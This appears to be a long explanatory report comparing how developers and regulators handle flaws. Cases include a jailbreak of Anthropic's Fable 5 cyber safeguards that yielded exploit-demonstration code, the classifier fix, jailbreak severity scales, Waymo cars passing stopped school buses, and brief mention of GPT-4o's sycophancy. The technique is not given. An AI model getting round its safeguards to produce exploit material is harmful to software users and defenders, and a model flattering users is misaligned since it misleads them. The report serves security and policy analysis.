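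Fable 5 had protections besides the classifiers. Anthropic trained the model itself to refuse dangerous requests and searched past conversations for patterns of misuse. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, even though some disliked this.

### The new classifier

To repair the flaw, Anthropic trained an improved safety classifier to recognise and block the behaviour the Amazon researchers had obtained. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Notifying users is an improvement on the hidden restrictions Anthropic placed on language-model research when it released Fable 5.

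The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't publish a false-positive rate for either the old or the new classifier. Even a small rate matters to someone who uses the model all day. In a hypothetical case where a programmer sends 200 harmless requests a day and the rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the interruptions go from one a day to four. The classifiers can also stop work that has little to do with programming. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives a security specialist's first-hand account of using Fable 5 to look for recent literature on jailbreaks and having the classifier hand the conversation to Opus 4.8.

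Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made or how much they varied.

It also didn't publish how often the old classifier blocked the technique. If the technique had always worked before the repair, the new classifier made it at least 100 times less likely to succeed, but if the old classifier already stopped it 95% of the time, the improvement was only about fivefold. An attacker who can keep trying may still succeed eventually, even if the new classifier blocks 99% of attempts.

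The figure also doesn't show how well the classifier stops other techniques. Anthropic says the classifier targets the behaviour in the report, so it may also stop people who reach that behaviour in another way. That would make it a better repair than a filter for certain words, but a test on the original technique can't confirm it. FAR.AI, a research organisation, used a broader measure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), comparing what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models.

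No repair is likely to stop every jailbreak technique. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber cites a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't rule out making the remaining jailbreaks harder to find, which a better classifier can do.

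Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, some users may therefore get the answer that the classifier stopped Fable 5 from giving. This doesn't matter if Anthropic is right that the answer is harmless, but then the repair didn't make anyone much safer. Blocking the answer in only one model makes little sense if the government was right to worry about the answer itself. The classifier is most useful if the main danger was that someone could develop the technique into something worse.

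### CAISI's tests

Anthropic supported its claims by reporting that government researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That includes the old safeguards, which the Amazon researchers had already bypassed, so CAISI apparently didn't regard the bypass as evidence that the whole system was weak.

CAISI hasn't published this assessment itself. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the new executive order on AI. The public therefore doesn't know how many attacks CAISI tried, how often they worked, or whether its researchers expressed reservations that Anthropic left out.

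The closest thing to an official confirmation is a post by Lutnick, quoted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), which said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The post confirms a review and its outcome, but not CAISI's description of the safeguards. Resilient Cyber overstates CAISI's role when it says that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic claimed only that CAISI had tested the safeguards and thought highly of them.

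Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations hardly influenced the decision to suspend it. It attributes the decision to a struggle among senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders. It also notes that Anthropic's system card, the technical document published with the two models, lists several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. If the government had a technical case for the suspension, it probably wasn't based mainly on testing by its own specialists.

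### Why Anthropic called the flaw minor

Anthropic's best argument is that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, could produce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. A criminal who wanted this help on 13 June could have used another model, while people who repair software lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

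Anthropic also argued that the response was disproportionate. It said internal teams, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Every developer's models have narrow jailbreaks. If one were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, Anthropic said, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

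Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The order fell well short of that standard. It was also poorly suited to the problem, because it restricted users by nationality and the bypass worked for Americans too.

### Why officials called it serious

The government never published a detailed case, but it had a reasonable one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model apart from their safeguards, and Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release. If Fable 5's safeguards fail, the public has access to what is effectively Mythos 5. According to Gold, the government said the jailbreak could give Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people can easily jailbreak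 Fable 5, the danger to national security could be large enough that a government would intervene if any other technology posed it.

On this view, what the Amazon researchers obtained matters less than how quickly they obtained it. If someone breaks into a bank vault on its third day in use, the bank should worry even if little was taken. The government couldn't know on 12 June whether the same technique would work on harder targets, or whether anyone else had found it. According to iTnews, officials were concerned that military intelligence services in China or Russia could misuse advanced models. A government that waits for proof of serious harm from a model like this may not act until after an attack.

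Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's complaint that the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. This objection doesn't depend on the flaw being severe, since a developer that seems to dismiss a small flaw may be expected to dismiss a large one too.

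Anthropic's own documents partly support the officials. Its first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, the company acknowledged the code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. It described the whole episode as routine defensive work, but its classifiers are supposed to block the automatic generation of exploits, and it lists exploit development as high-risk. Defenders do write such demonstrations to prove that a vulnerability is real. Still, the bypass produced at least one answer of a kind that Anthropic normally blocks for reasons beyond extra caution.

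### What would settle the dispute

The published evidence supports Anthropic's position on what the Amazon researchers obtained, since many weaker models could reproduce it. But that evidence comes from Anthropic, which didn't describe how it tested those models. A model that finds a vulnerability when shown the relevant page of code may not find it in a program of a million lines. If the weaker models had hints that Fable 5 didn't need, the comparison made the bypass look less useful than it was.

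A better test would use vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. Testers would apply the bypass to Fable 5 and count how many of 100 such vulnerabilities it found. If it found one or two, the safeguards would still be blocking access to the abilities that matter. If it found 60, the officials would have been right. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, which implies a result near zero, but it hasn't published figures from a test like this.

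Stopping a model for a few days while experts run such a test could be justified. An order that gave no details is harder to defend, because Anthropic needed them to check the finding and repair the safeguards.

### Reporting the next bypass

Anthropic started a programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website where organisations receive reports from security researchers. Anyone can submit a potential cybersecurity jailbreak there for review. The company was also setting up a team to watch the most important reporting channels around the clock. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to let the government test the new safeguards.

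Few companies accept jailbreak reports through their vulnerability programmes, so this is a useful addition, but it covers only one model and one kind of misuse. A month after Anthropic announced it, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) still concluded that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. The paper also says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

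Anthropic's staff must also decide which reports to deal with first, and the government needs to know which ones to worry about. CVSS scores rate the severity of flaws in conventional software, though imperfectly, as the EchoLeak case showed. Developers and governments had no shared equivalent for jailbreaks.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1.

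An assessor works through the scale in this order:

1. Score the capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The highest score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If the score is 0, stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.
2. Score its breadth, which is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
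3. Score the ease of weaponisation, which is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Score its discoverability. A technique that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0.
5. Add the four scores to find the provisional level, then raise the level if the sum understates the real danger. The assessor can't lower it.

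The first score, capability gain, concerns skill at hacking, while the third, ease of weaponisation, concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak scores high on the first if its output helps even experienced hackers, and high on the third if someone with no skill at prompting can use it. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. For example, if a model lists 100 suspected vulnerabilities and only five are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out those five.

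The draft gives several reasons for raising a jailbreak's level. One is that the jailbreak has revealed a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Others are that the developer cannot quickly mitigate the jailbreak, or that it becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed flaw. The last reason would have applied to the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

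A jailbreak's level also depends on the date, even when the model does exactly the same thing. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have given an attacker an enormous advantage. Every scanner now detects it, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it today scores 0 for capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

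### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, released version 1.0 of the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a similar system that also has four scores, each from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the first two scores measure how severe a jailbreak is, and the other two measure how likely someone is to find and use it.

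| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar attack abilities to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
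| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use. The Forum stresses that a 0 means the developer should handle the jailbreak through its usual policies and standard security ratings, not that the jailbreak is harmless. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the system before then.

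### One jailbreak on both scales

Suppose somebody posts a short jailbreak prompt for an imaginary company's model on a public website. A novice who pastes it into the model once gets automated help with two unrelated kinds of attack, finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. At first, no other available tool is nearly as good, and even experts could work much faster with the jailbroken model. Two years later, free models can do all of this without a jailbreak.

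| | CJS, at first | Forum, at first | CJS, two years later | Forum, two years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Breadth or scope | Highest | 3 | Not needed | 3 |
| Ease of use | Highest | 3 | Not needed | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Highest | 3 | Not needed | 3 |
| Result | CJS-4, critical | Critical | CJS-0, informational | Left to ordinary policies |

The first CJS result matches one of Anthropic's own examples. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company gave a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

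The two scales are more likely to disagree about a jailbreak with uneven scores. An example would be one that takes an expert months to develop, works on a single program and remains confidential, but reveals a critical vulnerability in software that most banks use. On Anthropic's scale, it gets 4 for capability gain and little or nothing for the rest, so its total falls far short of the maximum, though an assessor can then raise the level. In the Forum's framework, the high capability gain itself should stop the other scores from lowering the rating too far. Anthropic's draft therefore relies more on the assessor's judgement.

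Using the scales would not have settled the argument over Fable 5, but both sides would have known that they disagreed about the first score, capability gain, and needed a test to resolve it. If weaker public models could do everything the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, the capability gain was 0 and the bypass was a CJS-0, the lowest level. If the bypass gave access to the abilities of Mythos, as the government said, the capability gain was near the top, so the two sides could use the same scale and still be four levels apart.

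### Developers as authors of the scale

Anthropic published its draft within days of Fable 5's return. The draft turns the company's main argument in the dispute into a rule that a jailbreak giving an attacker nothing beyond existing tools can't rise above the lowest level on the initial score. The rule is sensible because blocking what people can easily get elsewhere does little for security and can hinder defenders, but Anthropic also had an obvious interest in it.

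The Forum is no more independent. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware found the Forum's framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the framework. Amazon's membership gives some balance, since its researchers reported the bypass, but Amazon also has its own models to protect.

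Resilient Cyber calls the four criteria a solid foundation, but warns that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have the same credibility problem as a vulnerability score maintained by software vendors. Developers could gain an advantage without cheating, because they choose which tools belong in the baseline, run many of the comparisons, and raise the baseline whenever they release a stronger model. If five companies release models that can all help with the same serious attack, a jailbreak of any one adds little to what the other four provide. Each company could then give its own jailbreak a low rating even though attackers had more help than before.

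A good score can also mislead people who use it for the wrong purpose. Resilient Cyber points out that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS, because the score doesn't show whether attackers are using a vulnerability or can reach the affected system. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live servers, but neither draft has a separate score for what the model can do in a particular deployment.

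Anthropic replies that the industry had no standard, and that an imperfect one is better than leaving developers and governments to argue about each jailbreak from scratch. It calls the scale an early draft, has asked academics, civil society and governments to criticise it, and says its partners and the government have already given feedback. Assessors can raise a level but never lower it, which also limits how far a company can play down a bad result. In the longer term, Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of advanced models. The companies also have knowledge that outsiders lack, and even they find the work difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting thresholds for cyber risk and testing whether a model has reached them can be challenging.

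These are good reasons for developers to write the first draft, but weaker reasons for them to own the final version or score flaws in their own systems. The newsletter Resilient Cyber suggests moving the work to an established body such as the Cloud Security Alliance, the Coalition for Secure AI or OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, AIVSS. The newsletter's author has an interest in the suggestion, as a founding member of AIVSS. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, but developers would have less control because NIST, the NSA and the bank JP Morgan are represented too.

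An independent owner would still need someone to check the capability-gain score, preferably with access to a version of the model without safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI have both done that kind of testing. CAISI has also tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the repair, but it would need the administration's permission to publish a score.

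## Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

Anthropic and the US government had no fixed rule for deciding how serious the Fable 5 bypass was. The test is much clearer for driverless cars that pass stopped school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, when a school bus is loading or unloading students with its red lights flashing. The main exception is for traffic on the far side of a divided road, as Pratt explains in *TxDOT urges drivers to reduce speeds, eliminate distractions near campuses* (2026). Anyone with a video of a car illegally passing a bus can count the violation.

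In 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, without hitting anyone. Waymo updated its software that November, but its cars continued to pass stopped buses. A year later, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate.

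### Why the cars drove on

Waymo designs its cars not to block "priority vehicles", including school buses. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this design caused no problems with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September.

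Waymo's engineers found this cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate of illegal passes. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus. It also includes other improvements around school buses, which the recall report doesn't describe.

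This explanation probably doesn't cover every pass. Education Week (2026) reported that bus cameras in Atlanta had recorded nine passes since May 2025, a period that starts months before the August release. In Austin, the school district counted 19 between the start of the school year in August and 20 November. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, so at least seven of the Austin passes either had some other cause or did not lead to a citation.

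### Bus cameras and company logs

On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA learnt of the incident from the news and opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought there had probably been similar incidents before.

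The Atlanta case also prompted Austin's school district to look through its footage. Cameras on its buses record vehicles that pass while the stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus, is out. The district's assistant police chief said no bus driver had reported a Waymo car, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The evidence had been in the footage for weeks, but nobody had searched it for driverless cars.

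Waymo relied partly on outsiders, but its own monitoring picked up an event on 22 September that the company later identified as the first result of the defect. No citation followed that event. Company logs can also show why a car moved, which a bus camera can't. But logs are less reliable when the company's system misreads the situation, because an illegal pass may then look legal.

That may be what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, according to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on an undivided road. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, an employee who can advise the cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No",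 and the car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

The bus's cameras showed that the car could not lawfully proceed, though the exchange with the assistant alone would suggest that it could. The November correction was of little use here because the car moved after a person gave it a wrong answer, not to get out of the bus's way.

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything can fall outside that order. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA therefore asked Waymo for video of these incidents, how the company had first learnt of each one, and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Failing to answer fully could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

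### Violations after the update

Waymo assured the Austin school district in writing on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November, in a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened since then. In one of them, a student was still in the road. Waymo didn't finish installing the correction until 17 November, so some or all of the five may have involved cars that didn't yet have it. But the district recorded another violation on 1 December, according to Republic World (2025), which an unfinished rollout can't explain.

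The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The pause would have prevented most of the violations immediately, whatever their cause, but it would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused.

After NHTSA noticed the letter, the head of its defects office e-mailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall (Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025)). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later.

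| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its first investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the correction |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after the remote assistant's wrong answer |
| 23 January | The NTSB announces its own investigation |
| 25 March | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles |

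*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo also tested its software on seven of the district's buses in December. More violations followed, bringing the district's total to 24 by mid-January. The NTSB later added the March incident to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

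The NTSB can't order Waymo to do anything, but companies usually adopt its recommendations, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so its finding on the probable cause may not come before early 2027.

NHTSA's recall query is the latest step. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA hasn't decided that the remedy failed and has withheld the total number of incidents. That total is probably higher than the public record suggests. Austin recorded 14 passes before Waymo's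 letter of 5 November and ten more by mid-January. If NHTSA counted those 14, at least 15 incidents must have happened after the update to make up a majority.

### What a recall requires

Under US vehicle-safety law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and remedy it free of charge. The report describes the defect, the vehicles affected, the remedy and the events that led to the recall. Recall repairs can be made by remote software update. Waymo owns all its cars and updates them this way, so it had finished the repair more than three weeks before it filed the report.

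After a manufacturer files a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate. If it decides after a hearing that the manufacturer hasn't reasonably met its duty, it can order specific further steps. This goes well beyond the instruction in NIST's SP 800-53 to "correct" flaws, because a regulator can re-examine the manufacturer's remedy and enforce its decision.

The law sets no failure rate below which a remedy counts as adequate, so a lot depends on how the manufacturer describes the defect. Waymo described it narrowly, as a car that has stopped or is stopping for a bus and then proceeds too early because it calculates that it is in the way. Under that description, the pass of 12 January is not evidence against the remedy, but it counts as another failure under NHTSA's much broader information request, which covered every pass, for any reason, while a stop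 arm was out. In the recall query, NHTSA will examine both the adequacy of the remedy and the causes of the later incidents. It needs to examine both because passing a stopped school bus endangers children whichever piece of software is responsible.

NHTSA also distinguishes a remedy from a temporary restriction. In spring 2026, Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, but NHTSA (2026) called these steps an interim remedy and asked Waymo to describe the permanent one.

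Restrictions at least work while they last. In another recall, Waymo reported that its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed, and it restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The problem came back, with 11 incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways and that the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The second recall that day was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

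It is harder to judge whether a remedy works when it depends on people, as it does with Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles and sent them an update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse it. A school bus camera can record whether a Waymo vehicle stays stopped, but it won't record whether Tesla drivers are still looking at their phones despite warnings that work as designed.

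NHTSA can also close an investigation without deciding that a flaw is gone. In April 2026 it closed its investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners summon their cars across a car park, because the incidents were few and minor and Tesla had released several fixes. The agency stressed that it had not ruled out a defect, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

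### Comparing before and after

The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before. Suppose the cars passed 18 buses in the nine school weeks before the fix, or two a week, and the fix then cut the rate by 60%, to 0.8 a week. Over the next 35 school weeks they would pass another 28, so about 61% of all the incidents would come after the fix.

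Counting by calendar week can also mislead in the other direction, by making a fall look larger than it was. Austin's district recorded an average of 1.5 passes a week up to 20 November, then five in the eight weeks to mid-January, or about 0.6 a week, which is a fall of more than half. But if holidays took up three of those eight weeks, the later rate was one per school week, and the fall was only a third. Even a fall of a third could easily be due to chance. At the old rate, the expected number of passes in five school weeks would be 7.5, and if passes happen independently, there is about a 24% chance of seeing five or fewer.

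The best denominator would be the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus, which is why NHTSA's request for that figure matters, but the figure isn't public. Miles driven are a poor substitute because a car can drive all night without meeting a school bus, though they are better than no denominator when the fleet is growing. Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, compared with 3,067 in the earlier school-bus recall, although the later figure includes a newer generation of its system.

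Incident counts can be compared only if reporting effort also stays constant. Austin reviewed its footage and found passes that nobody had noticed at the time. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented incidents, which could mean that none occurred or that nobody recorded them.

Waymo's best evidence is that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026). The summer holidays account for much of that time, and Austin's schools didn't reopen until 18 August. The district had also moved high-school bus stops off neighbourhood streets, according to *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts* (Aldis, 2026), which may have changed how often the cars met a stopped bus. Excluding the holidays, roughly 20 school weeks remain. If the district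 kept checking its cameras and issuing citations as before, Waymo would be very unlikely to go that long without a citation at the old rate.

Waymo's statement and NHTSA's are consistent with each other. The November correction may have left much of the problem unfixed, and later changes may have resolved it by the spring. In its recall query, NHTSA could then find that the remedy was inadequate when Waymo filed it but that the cars are now fine.

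### The argument from the overall record

Waymo answers criticism partly by citing its safety record. It claims a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. On these figures, the pause the district demanded could in principle cause more injuries than it prevents if people who would have taken a Waymo drive themselves instead.

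The company also says its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Its chief safety officer told CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that Waymo's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. Over 36 school weeks, 10,000 violations is about 280 a week, compared with 1.5 for Waymo. But there are far more human drivers, so Waymo's cars did better only if they accounted for more than about 0.5% of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin. They may well have, but Waymo hasn't published that share.

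In *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (2026), Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, criticised the company's claim of "material improvement". He wrote that improvement is "easier to get when you're 10x worse than you need to be".

I̶n any case, a good average doesn't cure a specific defect.

A carmaker with an excellent crash record still has to recall a model whose airbags don't inflate. Waymo seems to accept this, since its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided on a recall anyway. Unlike ordinary bad driving, a software defect is present in every car with the same release, so the mistake can recur across the fleet until the company changes the code.

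### What carries over to chatbots

Few rules for chatbots are as clear as the rule that drivers must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out. No law defines how much praise from a chatbot is too much, and clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers to people in distress often disagreed. But some behaviour is easy to check, such as whether the online shop's chatbot gives the 30-day return period. A developer could pick out rules that are as easy to check and publish how often its model breaks them.

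Waymo knew which cars had the faulty software and updated all 3,067 of them within 12 days. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update it even faster, but it can't find and update the copies of a model whose weights people have downloaded.

A vehicle manufacturer must report a safety defect and its plan for addressing the defect, even if nobody has been hurt. The EU and California reporting rules for AI do not require this for a flaw like GPT-4o's sycophancy.

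The bus camera is probably the hardest part to copy for chatbots. It belongs to the school district and records both human drivers and driverless cars on a public road, so Waymo can't choose what it captures. Chatbot conversations are private. Users can save their own, and researchers can simulate them, as Transluce did, but neither method gives outsiders a fair sample of how the system normally behaves. An independent auditor could get a fair sample if given access to randomly selected real conversations, but this would mean one more stranger reading them.

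## What different kinds of fix change

Waymo changed the part of its software that made its cars keep driving. Fixes for chatbots and AI assistants often change the text the model reads, the answers that reach the user or the tools the model can use, rather than the source of the problem. Developers leave the model's weights alone partly because changing them takes longer, and partly because it may hide a behaviour without removing it, as several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found.

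### Fixes that leave the weights alone

When an online shop's chatbot gives the wrong return period, the fastest fix is to add a sentence to the system prompt, though the mistake may come back when a customer phrases the question oddly. The new sentence can also affect unrelated answers. For example, Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short lowered one evaluation score by 3%.

The shop could instead add a classifier that blocks answers with the wrong number. This takes longer, because someone has to collect examples and train it, but the shop can later retrain it without changing the main model. The classifier will miss some wrong answers and block some correct ones. The shop can make these false positives less annoying by rerouting blocked requests to a second model. The customer then gets an answer, though probably a worse one, and the second model may have the same flaw.

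If customers can talk a shop's chatbot into refunds they aren't owed, the shop can remove the chatbot's refund tool in minutes. The chatbot may still promise a refund, but it can't issue one. Customers who are owed refunds then have to wait for a member of staff.

Infrastructure repairs are the most like conventional bug fixes. When Anthropic corrected the rules that sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers, it removed the cause without changing the model. Diagnosis usually takes most of the time. A repair can also expose another fault, as Anthropic found when it removed an old workaround from its sampling code.

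Developers can roll back a system without diagnosing the flaw, as long as an earlier version works better. But a rollback also discards any improvements in the update and brings back the older version's flaws.

Withdrawing a system prevents further harm from all its flaws, including those nobody has found, but users also lose everything useful it did. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on the day it received the government's order. When a model is withdrawn, people turn to other products, which may have the same flaw. The withdrawn model will also still have the flaw when it returns, unless the developer has fixed it.

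The table shows where each of the eight cases fits. The times are only a rough guide, because some start when the flaw was discovered and others cover only installing the fix.

| Case | Main change | Time | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's flattery | System prompt, then rollback | About a day for the rollback | Milder flattery in the restored version |
| Claude's three bugs | Routing rules, server settings, sampling code | Six weeks from the first bug to the last fix | No known trace of these bugs |
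| ChatGPT and distress | Further training | Over five weeks from acknowledgement to the new model | Bad answers to less explicit signs of danger |
| EchoLeak in Copilot | Patches on Microsoft's servers | Nearly five months | Confusion between instructions and data |
| FLARE-AI | None, since it only carries reports | – | The flaw, until a recipient acts |
| Government testing | Software fix for ChatGPT Agent, new classifier structure for Claude | One business day for ChatGPT Agent | Probably other ways to hijack the agent |
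| Fable 5 bypass | Withdrawal, then a classifier with rerouting | Same day, then under three weeks | The underlying hacking ability |
| Waymo and school buses | Driving software | 12 days to install | Passes with other causes |

### Narrowing Fable 5's biology filter

A filter that blocks too much is itself a flaw that a developer can measure and correct. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The company's tests had suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't find elsewhere, and its classifier couldn't yet reliably tell dangerous questions from ordinary ones. A patient who wanted help with a lab result therefore got an answer from a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

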